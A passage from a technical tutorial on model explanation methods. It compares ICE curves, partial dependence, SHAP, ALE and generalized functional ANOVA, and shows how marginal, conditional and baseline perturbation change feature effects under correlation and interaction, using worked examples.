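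The choice of reference also helps explain why papers classify ICE curves differently. Fumagalli and colleagues list them as full effects with a baseline, whereas in *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues treat mean-centred ICE curves as full effects with marginal perturbation. *GRANITE* reconciles the two by distinguishing a single curve from the whole set, which contains the other features' values in the proportions found in the data. The formulas above suggest a simpler answer, that even a single curve gives a marginal effect if we subtract its average and a baseline effect if we subtract its height at one point.

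Both operations are called "centring". Goldstein and colleagues shift the curves so that they all meet at one value of the feature, preferably its minimum or maximum. The scikit-learn guide *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* describes the same operation, using the first value on the horizontal axis. Herbinger and colleagues instead subtract each curve's mean. The table shows each version for X₁, with "anchored" for curves that meet at one value.

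| What the plot contains | Where X₂ = 1 | Where X₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ICE curves | 3v + x₃ + 2x₄ | −3v + x₃ + 2x₄ |
| Mean-centred ICE curves | 3v | −3v |
| ICE curves anchored at −2 | 3(v + 2) | −3(v + 2) |
| Derivative ICE curves (slopes) | 3 | −3 |
| SHAP points at X₁ = v | 1.5v | −1.5v |
| PD curve | 0 | 0 |

For a marginal effect, the mean has to be taken over the feature's distribution in the data. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that an evenly spaced grid can put many values in the gap between outliers and ordinary observations. Averaging a curve over such a grid gives these rare or nonexistent values far too much weight.

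### Differences in height

Raw ICE curves can differ widely in height without any interaction. In the running model, the curves for X₁ have height x₃ + 2x₄ at v = 0. These heights have a variance of 13, none of which is related to X₁. At v = 1, the variance is 22, of which the interaction contributes only 9.

The plot for X₃ is an even clearer case. X₃ doesn't interact with any other feature, so every ICE curve rises by exactly 2 between X₃ = −1 and X₃ = 1. But the curves' heights have a variance of 17, because they include 3x₁x₂ and 2x₄. More than half of that variance comes from the interaction between X₁ and X₂.

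Goldstein and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the outcome was X₁² + X₂ plus noise. They fitted a model that could include an interaction between the two features. Its ICE curves for X₁ were nearly parallel parabolas at different heights, which shows that the model had learned almost no interaction.

Centring removes differences in height between the curves, which makes differences in shape easier to see. In the Boston housing data, Goldstein and colleagues used a random forest to predict the median home price in each census tract. The PD curve for the average age of the homes was largely flat, perhaps declining slightly. After centring, some individual curves clearly rose and others fell, and the differences between them reached about 14 percent of the range of prices.

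The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* uses ICE curves to show how a random forest's predicted probability of cervical cancer changes with age. For most women, the prediction rises at around age 50. For a few women with high predicted probabilities at a young age, it changes little with age. When the curves are anchored at age 14, most stay near zero until about 45.

A drawback of anchored curves is that their spread depends on the anchor. With an anchor at −2, the two lines for X₁ start together, are 12 apart at v = 0 and 24 apart at v = 2. Their slopes are 3 and −3 everywhere, but the widening gap makes the interaction look stronger at higher values of X₁. If we anchored the curves at 2 instead, the gap would widen towards lower values.

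Derivative ICE curves avoid this problem because they plot the slope of each ICE curve. For X₁, they are two horizontal lines at 3 and −3. If a feature has no interactions, all its derivative curves coincide. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each feature value to show where interactions are concentrated. In the housing data, the slopes were close to zero for all tracts where the average home age was below about 60 years. Above that age, some slopes were positive and others negative.

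The same method worked well on their simulation in which the sign of X₃ determines whether X₂ raises or lowers the outcome. Changing X₃ matters only when it crosses zero, and the slopes for X₃ varied almost exclusively where X₃ was between −0.025 and 0.025. However, slopes are harder to compute than predictions, and *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* calls the derivative plot slow and "rather impractical". The predictions of tree ensembles also change in steps, so the exact slope is zero almost everywhere and one has to estimate slopes over wider intervals.

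### Why the remaining spread comes from interactions

Herbinger and colleagues state the property that makes centring work as an axiom, local decomposability. A local effect of feature 1 satisfies it if the effect contains only terms of the functional decomposition that involve feature 1:

local effect at v = g₁(v) + sum over interactions S that contain feature 1 of w_S × g_S(v, the observation's other values in S).

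Raw ICE curves violate the axiom because they also include terms that don't involve feature 1. Mean-centred ICE curves satisfy it with every weight w_S equal to 1, and Shapley values satisfy it with weight 1/k for an interaction among k features. The slopes used in accumulated local effects, a method for correlated features, also satisfy it.

At a fixed v, the main effect g₁(v) is the same for every observation, so it cancels when we subtract the average. Only interactions that involve feature 1 can make the local effects differ.

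This is easiest to see with a model that has a main effect as well, such as Herbinger and colleagues' example

F = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₁X₂,

where the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. At v = −1, the raw ICE curve for X₁ has height −1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂ = x₃ − 1. The spread of the raw curves at this point comes entirely from X₃, which doesn't interact with X₁, while the feature that does interact has dropped out. To centre a curve, we subtract its mean, x₂ + x₃, which leaves −1 − x₂. The −1 is the main effect, common to all observations, and the spread now comes entirely from X₂.

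SHAP points at one feature value differ for the same reason, but they vary less than the ICE curves. In the running model, the mean-centred ICE curves have a variance of 9v² at v, and the SHAP points have a variance of 2.25v², a quarter as much. The ratio is 1/9 for an interaction among three features and 1/25 for one among five. If the model relies on high-order interactions, the SHAP points can therefore form a narrow band even when the ICE curves are widely spread.

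For SHAP, the guarantee holds if we fill in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, because conditioning on the known features can create interactions that the model does not have.

### What the plots leave out

A PD curve doesn't show how much the individual curves vary, so it can mislead even when it isn't flat. Goldstein and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the quality scores of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The PD curve rose steadily with pH, but for many wines with little alcohol, the predicted score fell as pH increased from low values. Between the lowest and highest pH, scores varied by roughly 40 percent of the range of the response.

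ICE and SHAP plots show that a feature's effect differs between individual predictions, but they don't show which other features are responsible. The usual remedy is to colour the curves or points by a second feature. If we colour the ICE curves for X₁ by X₂, all the rising lines get one colour and the falling lines the other. In the housing data, Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by the number of rooms. Predicted prices generally rose with the age of the homes in tracts with many rooms and fell with age in tracts with few.

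Colour can also mislead if the curves are not centred. In the running model, the raw curves for X₁ average 3 at v = 0 when X₃ = 1 and −3 when X₃ = −1. Colouring them by X₃ would therefore separate them quite well, although X₃ does not interact with X₁. After centring, the colours are completely mixed.

Colouring by one feature at a time also fails for some interactions among three features. Suppose the term were 3X₁X₂X₃, with X₂ and X₃ still independent and equal to −1 or 1. The slope would be 3 when X₂ and X₃ have the same sign and −3 otherwise. If we coloured by either X₂ or X₃ alone, each colour would have as many rising lines as falling ones. We would have to colour by both features together to separate the rising lines from the falling ones. Herbinger and colleagues note that when interactions are complex, patterns are hard to recognise in both ICE and SHAP plots, even with colour.

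An interaction in the model may not exist in the data, because a flexible model can learn interactions from noise, and its ICE curves will show them. Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test. They fit an additive model, create new outcomes by adding reshuffled residuals to its predictions, and train the original kind of model on these outcomes. They do this 19 times and hide the real ICE plot among the 19 artificial ones. If there were no real interaction, a viewer would pick out the real plot only one time in 20. In the depression trial, the plot for treatment was easy to identify. In the wine data, the plot for pH was easy to confuse with at least one artificial plot, so the evidence for a real interaction was much weaker, despite the large differences between the curves.

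### A flat curve does not make a feature irrelevant

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish several meanings of the statement that a feature is irrelevant. Three of them are useful here:

- The function never changes when the feature changes.
- The outcome is statistically independent of the feature.
- The outcome is independent of the feature once all other features are known.

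These can differ even when the features are independent. In their example, two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one shows heads. Seeing only one coin doesn't help you predict the outcome, but if you already know one coin, the other determines it.

If we treat the model's prediction as the outcome, X₂ in the running model is like one of these coins. The distribution of predictions is the same for X₂ = 1 and X₂ = −1, because X₁ is symmetric around zero. But once the other features are known, X₂ determines whether the interaction adds 3X₁ or subtracts it.

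X₁ also has a flat PD curve, but it isn't independent of the prediction. When X₁ = v, the variance of the predictions is 9v² + 13, which rises from 13 at v = 0 to 49 at v = 2. A large value of X₁ therefore makes extreme predictions much more likely without changing their average. A flat PD curve shows only that the average stays the same, which is weaker than any of the three meanings of irrelevance.

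A Shapley value of zero does not show that a feature never contributes, either. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature that never contributes gets zero, but so can one whose positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, if F = x₁ − 2x₁x₂ and the features are independent standard normals, then at the point (1, 1) feature 1 contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added last, so its Shapley value is zero.

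Flat ICE curves are better evidence that a model ignores a feature, because the plot shows each curve separately and opposite effects cannot cancel. They still cover only the combinations of the other features that occur in the data. For example, if X₂ were 0 in every available observation, all ICE curves for X₁ would be flat, even though the model would respond to X₁ when X₂ = 1.

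## Filling in the other features: baseline, marginal and conditional perturbation

The payoff v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known, but a model cannot run with some of its inputs missing. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, and we want v(floor area) for a flat of 30 m². We keep the 30 m² and have to supply a number of rooms. Baseline perturbation always uses the same reference value, such as four. Marginal perturbation averages the predictions over the room counts of all homes in the data, including eight-room houses. Conditional perturbation averages only over the room counts of homes with about 30 m². These methods can give different effects even if we count interactions in the same way.

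### What each method does to correlations

Write x_S for the known values and R for the remaining features. The three payoffs are

baseline: v(S) = F(x_S, b_R), where b is a fixed reference point

marginal: v(S) = average of F(x_S, X_R) over all observations

conditional: v(S) = average of F(x_S, X_R) over observations with X_S = x_S.

In the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues, the data influence the explanation more as we move from baseline to marginal to conditional perturbation. Baseline perturbation depends on the data only if we use them to choose the baseline b. Marginal perturbation copies all the unknown features from the same observation, so it preserves the correlations among them but breaks their correlations with the known features. Conditional perturbation preserves both sets of correlations.

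Fumagalli and colleagues also prove when the choice of perturbation makes no difference. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional payoffs are equal. If the model is linear, marginal payoffs equal baseline payoffs with the feature means as the baseline, even if the features are correlated. With independent features, marginal and baseline payoffs are also equal for models that contain products of different features, such as x₁x₂, but not for models that are nonlinear in a single feature. For example, if F = x₁² and x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, the pure effect of x₁ is x₁² with a baseline of 0 and x₁² − 1 with marginal perturbation.

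A baseline of averages may also be a point that never occurs. In the running model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, X₃ is always −1 or 1, so its mean of 0 is not a possible value. This is harmless here because f is linear in X₃. If the model contained X₃² instead of X₃, that term would be 1 for every observation and 0 at the baseline, so X₃ would appear to have an effect.

### Two correlated features that do not interact

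In the running model, X₃ and X₄ don't interact with any feature, but they are correlated because X₄ is normally distributed around X₃ with variance 1. This correlation doesn't change their effects under marginal perturbation, where the pure, partial and full effects of X₃ are all x₃ and those of X₄ are all 2x₄.

Under conditional perturbation, learning X₄ also tells us something about X₃. A value x₄ is e^(2x₄) times as likely if X₃ = 1 as if X₃ = −1, which follows from dividing the two normal densities. Both values of X₃ are equally common overall, so the expected value of X₃ given x₄ is

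(e^(2x₄) − 1) / (e^(2x₄) + 1) = tanh(x₄).

The pure effect of X₄ is therefore 2x₄ + tanh(x₄). At x₄ = 1 it is 2.76, compared with 2 under marginal perturbation. The extra 0.76 comes from the X₃ term in the model, but it is counted in the effect of X₄ because a high X₄ makes X₃ = 1 more likely.

For the full effect, the other three features are known first. Before X₄ is revealed, its expected value is x₃, so the expected prediction is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₃. After it is revealed, the prediction is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄. The difference is

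full effect of X₄ = 2(x₄ − x₃).

The corresponding table in *GRANITE*, by Herbinger and colleagues, gives 2x₄ plus the expected value of X₃ given x₄ for both the pure and the full effect. That is correct for the pure effect, but the paper's own definition of a full effect leads to 2(x₄ − x₃), so the full-effect entry appears to be a mistake.

The same steps give X₃ a pure effect of 3x₃ and a full effect of x₃ − tanh(x₄). The results for an observation with X₃ = X₄ = 1 are as follows.

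| Effect | X₃, marginal | X₃, conditional | X₄, marginal | X₄, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.76 |
| Partial | 1 | 1.62 | 2 | 1.38 |
| Full | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0 |

The conditional full effect of X₄ is zero although the model multiplies X₄ by 2. If we know that X₃ is 1, we already expect X₄ to be 1, so learning that it is 1 doesn't change the expected prediction. For an observation with X₃ = −1 and X₄ = 1, the full effect would be 4, because X₄ is two units higher than expected. Conditional perturbation also reverses the ranking of the two features in this example. X₄ has twice the effect of X₃ under marginal perturbation, but X₃ has the larger effect in all three conditional rows.

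### Correlation alone can create interactions

The three conditional effects differ because the payoffs contain an interaction between X₃ and X₄. The recursion from the functional decomposition gives

m(3,4) = v(3,4) − v(3) − v(4) + v(none) = −2x₃ − tanh(x₄),

which is −2.76 when both features are 1. The pure effects count the information that the two features share twice, and this negative term corrects for the double counting.

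Fumagalli and colleagues derive the general result for a linear model of two correlated normal features, F = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ, then the conditional decomposition is

main effect of x₁: (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁

main effect of x₂: (β₂ + ρβ₁)x₂

interaction: −ρ(β₂x₁ + β₁x₂).

The model has no interaction, but its decomposition has one whenever ρ and at least one of the coefficients are nonzero. Under baseline or marginal perturbation, a gap between a feature's pure and full effects proves that the feature interacts with another one, but under conditional perturbation the gap may come from correlation alone. A difference between an M-plot and PredDiff values, which are both conditional, therefore doesn't prove that the model has interactions.

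### How large the marginal–conditional gap is

Herbinger and colleagues prove a formula for the difference between conditional and marginal payoffs. It uses the density ratio

w = p(X_R given x_S) / p(X_R),

which is above 1 for values of the unknown features that are more common among observations with the known values than in the data as a whole. We can turn a marginal average into a conditional one by weighting each term by w. Therefore

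conditional v(S) − marginal v(S) = marginal average of (w − 1) × F(x_S, X_R).

Pure, partial and full effects are all weighted sums of payoffs, so we can find the gap between the conditional and marginal versions of any of them by applying that effect's usual formula to the differences between the conditional and marginal payoffs.

For example, if x₄ = 1, the probability that X₃ = 1 is 0.88 instead of 0.5. The weights are 1.76 for X₃ = 1 and 0.24 for X₃ = −1. The part of the prediction that involves X₃ and X₄ is 3 in one case and 1 in the other, so the difference in payoffs is

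0.5 × 0.76 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.76 × 1 = 0.76,

which is tanh(1), as before.

Because w averages 1, the formula is also the covariance between the weight and the prediction. The gap is zero if the known and unknown features are independent, since w is then always 1. It is also zero if the prediction doesn't vary with the unknown features. Strong correlation causes a large gap only if the model also responds to the features that correlate with the known ones. The theorem requires that the ratio exist, which rules out cases such as a continuous feature that is an exact copy of another.

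Herbinger and colleagues compared the PD curve with the M-plot, its conditional counterpart, for temperature and for humidity in the bicycle rental data. The curves differed most at low and high values, where the weather and time of day are least like those in the data as a whole.

### M-plots and accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes the problem that conditional curves are meant to solve. A PD curve evaluates the model at every combination of the chosen value with the other features' values in the data. If the features are strongly correlated, many of these combinations lie far from any observation, and the model has to extrapolate. The M-plot avoids this by averaging only over nearby observations:

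M(v) = average of F(X) over observations with X₁ = v.

In practice, we average the predictions for observations whose X₁ lies in a small interval around v. But the M-plot also includes the effects of correlated features. In the running model, X₃ tends to increase with X₄, so the M-plot for X₄ combines the effects of both. It is 2v + tanh(v), which has a slope of 3 at v = 0, although the prediction rises by only 2 per unit of X₄. In regression, this problem is called omitted variable bias.

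Apley's solution is the accumulated local effects curve, or ALE curve. It averages the slopes of the predictions instead of their levels and then adds the slopes up:

ALE(v) = integral from z₀ to v of [average of ∂F/∂x₁ over observations with X₁ = z] dz − constant.

The starting point z₀ lies near the smallest observed value, and the constant makes the curve average zero over the data. For a model without usable derivatives, such as a tree ensemble, and in practice for all models, we use differences:

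1. Divide the range of X₁ into K intervals with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K, usually so that each contains the same number of observations.
2. For each observation in interval k, compute the prediction with X₁ at the upper edge and at the lower edge, keeping its other features fixed, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains v.
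5. Subtract the curve's average over the data.

As a formula, before step 5,

ALE(v) = sum over intervals k up to v of (1/n_k) × sum over observations i in interval k of [F(z_k, other features of i) − F(z_{k−1}, other features of i)],

where n_k is the number of observations in the interval.

Averaging predictions can give a different slope from averaging changes in prediction, as a small example shows. Let F = x₁ + 2x₂, with four observations (x₁, x₂) at (0.4, 0), (0.8, 1), (1.2, 1) and (1.6, 2), and split x₁ into intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. The average prediction is 1.6 in the lower interval and 4.4 in the upper one, while the average x₁ rises by 0.8, so the M-plot has a slope of 3.5. For the ALE curve, we move each observation from one edge of its interval to the other and keep x₂ fixed. The x₂ term cancels, so every difference is 1 and the ALE curve has the correct slope of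 1.

Apley tested the three curves on 200 observations where X₁ and X₂ lay close to the line x₁ = x₂. The outcome was X₁ + X₂², and the model was a regression tree with 100 leaves. At small values of X₁, the PD curve was much too high because it included the tree's predictions for small X₁ combined with large X₂, where there were no data. The M-plots for the two features were nearly identical, and each mixed the effects of both features. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola.

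In a second test, Apley added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on 50 simulated datasets. In cross-validation the network explained about 97 percent of the variance, close to the theoretical maximum, but many of its PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time. So a good test score doesn't guarantee a reliable PD curve, because the test data don't include the combinations of feature values that the curve uses.

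"Inaccurate" here means that the curve differs from the process that generated the data. The PD curve still correctly describes how the fitted model behaves on average when the features are combined at random.

ALE curves also take less computation than PD curves. An ALE curve needs two predictions per observation, however many intervals there are, while a PD curve needs one per observation for each point on the curve. A PD curve with 50 points therefore needs 25 times as many predictions as an ALE curve.

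ALE is harder to interpret when correlated features also interact. If F = x₁x₂ and both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the PD curve for x₁ is flat at zero. The average slope at x₁ = z is the expected value of x₂ there, ρz. ALE adds up these slopes to give the parabola ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, although every ICE curve is a straight line. (Apley gives ρ(x₁² − 1), which is twice what the definition implies and equals the centred M-plot.) Because the ALE curve joins small changes from different observations, it need not describe what would happen to any one observation if its x₁ changed by a large amount. Apley considers it unclear which main effect is more meaningful here, and recommends looking at the interaction as well.

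### A noise feature with a large effect

Fumagalli and colleagues tested all nine combinations of perturbation method and kind of effect on simulated data. There were four standard normal features, with the same correlation between every pair, and the outcome was

2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

plus a little noise. The fourth feature plays no role. They fitted a linear model with the correct terms and explained its prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1), averaging over 30 repetitions.

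The perturbation methods agreed when the correlation was 0. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional pure effects of all four features, including the noise feature, were about equally large, and the conditional full effects were small. We can calculate the exact values from the formula and the properties of the normal distribution.

| Effect at (1, 1, 1, 1) | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
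|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, pure, marginal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 1, pure, conditional | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Feature 1, full, marginal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature 1, full, conditional | 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Feature 4 (noise), pure, conditional | 0 | 3.5 | 6.37 |
| Feature 4 (noise), full, conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the prediction of 8 is 7.1 above average. If we learn that any one of the features is 1, we can infer that the others are probably close to 1 too, which accounts for most of the 7.1. Once three features are known, the last one adds almost nothing. We therefore can't use a conditional pure effect to identify which features the model uses, and the model may still use a feature whose conditional full effect is small. The noise feature's full effect is exactly zero because the other three features already determine the prediction.

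The marginal effects of the noise feature are zero throughout, but correlation can still change other marginal effects. The marginal pure effect of feature 3 rises from 2 to 2.9 when the correlation is 0.9, because the triple interaction multiplies feature 3 by x₁x₂, which then averages 0.9.

### Correlation and interaction in the same model

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give an example where a marginal SHAP value is misleading. The model is

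f = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂,

and the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The marginal SHAP value of feature 1 is x₁ + x₁x₂ − 0.3. At the point (1, −0.7) this is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.

Raising x₁ by one unit while x₂ stays at −0.7 lowers the prediction by 0.4, because the main effect adds 0.4 and the interaction subtracts 0.8. The table compares the effects of feature 1 under each method. The conditional values assume normally distributed features.

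| Perturbation | Pure | Partial (SHAP) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, correlation 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Marginal, correlation 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Conditional, correlation 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.41 | −0.48 |

The marginal pure effect falls from 1 to 0.4 because the correlation raises the average prediction by 0.6. With conditional perturbation, the SHAP value is positive rather than zero, even though raising x₁ would lower the prediction. Hiabu and colleagues recommend reporting main effects and interactions separately so that they can't cancel and give a SHAP value of zero. However, their decomposition uses marginal averages, so it still depends on predictions for unrealistic combinations of features.

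### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional perturbation when features are correlated. Some object that marginal perturbation evaluates the model at unrealistic inputs, and others that conditional perturbation can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

An extreme case illustrates both objections. Suppose X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and both have mean 0. The four models below then make identical predictions for every possible observation. These are their SHAP values when both features are 1.

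| Model | Marginal: X₁, X₂ | Conditional: X₁, X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 101x₁ − 100x₂ | 101, −100 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to X₂ even in the model that doesn't use it. Marginal SHAP gives correct coefficients for each model, but in the last row it attributes 101 and −100 to two features that together change the prediction by 1.

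Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal perturbation on causal grounds. A model's inputs are numbers that we can set as we like, so to learn how one input affects the output, we should set it and leave the others as they are, which breaks its correlations with them. If two features have a common cause, conditioning on an observed value of one changes what we expect of the other, but setting it does not. A feature that the model ignores cannot affect the output, so it should get no credit. They therefore warn against "improving" SHAP by approximating conditional averages more accurately.

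Shapley's own requirements allow credit for a feature the model doesn't use. They require zero credit only for a feature that never changes the payoff, and under conditional perturbation an unused feature can change it. To rule this out, we need another requirement, called Dummy, which applies to the model itself and gives zero credit to any feature that never changes F.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no importance, but conditional SHAP gave it some, and adding it to the list of features to explain reduced the conditional importance of the others. Conditional explanations therefore depend on which unused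 features someone chooses to include.

Chen and colleagues point out that conditional SHAP can be useful when a lender leaves a protected characteristic out of a model. The model may still rely on it indirectly through correlated features. Conditional SHAP can reveal this, while marginal SHAP always gives the missing characteristic an attribution of zero. They add that a simple analysis of correlations can also find these correlated features.

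They think the choice depends on the purpose, and they support this with one experiment for each side. For the marginal side, they trained a logistic regression on loan data to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking.

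The marginal ranking was bound to do best in this experiment, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is β(x − mean), which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment is still a fair illustration of what the marginal value means, but real applicants may not be able to change one feature without changing others.

In an example that favours conditional perturbation, Chen and colleagues used gene expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP at every position in the ranking. The researcher here wants to learn about the biology, and which of several correlated genes the model uses is an accident of fitting.

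But they got similar results with marginal SHAP after replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. For this purpose, changing the model may be better than changing the explanation method.

The case against marginal perturbation is strongest for flexible models. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, examine what happens when we shuffle one feature's values independently of the others, which is a form of marginal perturbation. For a linear model fitted by least squares, they prove that the expected increase in total squared error is

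2β² × sum over observations of (x − mean)².

The correlations do not appear in this formula, so the result of shuffling depends only on the size of the coefficient and the spread of the feature. This is not guaranteed for a tree ensemble or neural network. Predictions from these models far from the data depend on details of the fitting procedure, as in Apley's simulations, and the average gives them the same weight as realistic ones. According to their subtitle, variable importance requires "at least one more model", for example one refitted without the feature.

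Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also consider unrestricted shuffling flawed. Their alternatives include conditional importance scores and a version of ALE that restricts where the model is evaluated. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland raised a similar objection for risk management, where marginal SHAP can give highly correlated features implausibly large values, like the 101 and −100 above.

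Defenders of marginal perturbation can reply that the model's predictions for unusual inputs are real properties of the model. Molnar and colleagues agree that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is outside the data. This matters if the inputs may change after deployment, for instance because a sensor breaks and its readings no longer match the others. The last model in the table would then make wild predictions, and only the marginal values show this risk.

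The reply is less convincing if the inputs will always resemble the data, because a dishonest developer can exploit the extrapolation. Two models can agree on every real applicant and still have different marginal explanations. Hiabu and colleagues cite experiments that used a model's behaviour outside the data to hide the importance of protected features. However, they don't think conditional perturbation solves the problem, since it spreads credit across correlated features whether or not the model uses them.

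ALE avoids much of this conflict for curves. An unused feature has a flat ALE curve because every difference in prediction is zero, and ALE moves each observation only to the edges of its own interval. This approach does not carry over to Shapley values, which require payoffs for groups of features, not just small changes in one.

Conditional payoffs are also hard to estimate. With continuous features, rarely more than one observation has exactly the known values, so we need either a model of the distribution or a rule for which observations are similar enough. Chen and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution. Herbinger and colleagues instead estimate v(i) by averaging over observations in the same range of feature i. For v(all but i), they train a decision tree to predict feature i from the others and average over observations in the same leaf. A coarse tree misses some of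 the correlation, while a very fine one gives noisy averages because each leaf has few observations. Two conditional explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ simply because they estimate the distribution differently.

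## Decompositions designed for correlated features

The recursion behind the functional decomposition separates main effects from interactions cleanly only when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the decomposition's terms are usually correlated too, whether we fill in the unknown features from their marginal or conditional distribution. The "pure" effect then no longer corresponds to a separate part of the model's variance.

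For example, suppose a model returns 1 if two binary features both equal 1 and 0 otherwise, so F = x₁x₂. Both features are 0 in five eighths of the observations, and each of the other three combinations occurs in one eighth. Each feature therefore equals 1 in a quarter of the observations, and their correlation is 1/3.

With marginal perturbation, the average prediction rises by 1/4 when x₁ goes from 0 to 1, because x₂ equals 1 in a quarter of the data. With conditional perturbation, it rises by 1/2, because x₂ equals 1 in half of the observations where x₁ equals 1. The correlation between the interaction and the main effect of x₁ is 1/3 with marginal perturbation and −1/3 with conditional perturbation, so neither method separates the interaction from the main effect.

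### Hierarchical orthogonality

The generalized functional ANOVA rules out this overlap by definition. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features:

average of g_S(x_S) × h(x_T) = 0 for every proper subset T of S and every function h.

This condition is called hierarchical orthogonality. It also gives every term except the constant an average of zero. Terms that are not nested, such as the main effects of two correlated features, can still be correlated.

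*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to work by the statisticians Stone and Huang in the 1990s. In 2007, Giles Hooker turned it into the optimisation problem of finding, among all sets of terms that satisfy the condition, the set whose sum is closest to F in mean squared error over the data. Lengerich and colleagues similarly describe a pure interaction as variance that no smaller subset of features can represent.

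For two binary features, we can find the solution by hand. We write the four predictions in a table with a row for each value of x₁ and a column for each value of x₂. We then move each row's average into the main effect of x₁, and each column's remaining average into the main effect of x₂, weighting by how common each combination is. One round is enough if the features are independent, but here removing the column averages makes the row averages nonzero again, so we have to repeat the process. The effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 1 is 0.5 after the first round, 0.389 after the second and 0.377 after the third, and it converges to 3/8. The interaction is then 1/16 at (0, 0), 5/16 at (1, 1) and −5/16 at the other two points.

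The marginal effect of 1/4 is the average change in the prediction if we switch x₁ from 0 to 1 for everyone. The conditional effect of 1/2 is the slope from a regression of the predictions on x₁ alone, and the generalized effect of 3/8 is the coefficient of x₁ in a regression on both features. In any model with two features, the generalized main effects give the best additive approximation to the model over the data.

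The next table splits up the variance of F, scaled so that the total is 112.

| | Marginal | Generalized | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the two main effects | 24 | 54 | 96 |
| Variance of the interaction | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| Covariance between the main effects, counted twice | 8 | 18 | 32 |
| Covariance of the main effects with the interaction, counted twice | 32 | 0 | −64 |
| Total | 112 | 112 | 112 |

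Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, calculate each term's share of the variance from its own variance plus its covariances with the other terms, so that the shares add up to 1. By this rule, the interaction's share is 36 percent in the generalized decomposition, and would be 57 percent in the marginal one and 14 percent in the conditional one. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) cautions that how such an index is split into parts can affect the conclusions.

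In the running model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, the generalized terms are 3x₁x₂, x₃ and 2x₄. The correlation between X₃ and X₄ creates no interaction here, although it does under conditional perturbation. The covariance between these two features contributes 4 units of variance, and the rule of Chastaing and colleagues assigns 2 to each feature. The shares of the total variance are 9/22 for the interaction, 3/22 for X₃ and 10/22 for X₄.

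### When there is exactly one solution

A decomposition can't be unique if one feature is an exact copy of another, so we have to limit the dependence between features.

Chastaing and colleagues proved that a unique decomposition exists if, for every way of splitting the features into two groups, the joint density is always at least some fixed positive fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. A density that lies between two positive constants meets this condition. Correlated normal features don't. With a positive correlation, for example, as x₁ gets very high and x₂ very low, the joint density shrinks towards zero relative to the density under independence.

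*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) requires two other conditions. First, no group of features may fully determine a feature outside the group. Second, a matrix built from the strongest possible correlations between functions of different groups must be positive definite. Two normal features meet both conditions if their correlation is strictly between −1 and 1.

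The paper calls these assumptions reasonable, but the second becomes stricter as features are added. If some function of X₁ has a correlation of 0.5 or more with some function of X₂, that assumption fails as soon as we add a third feature that is independent of both. Yet an independent feature can't make the decomposition of the other two ambiguous. The assumption is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a unique decomposition.

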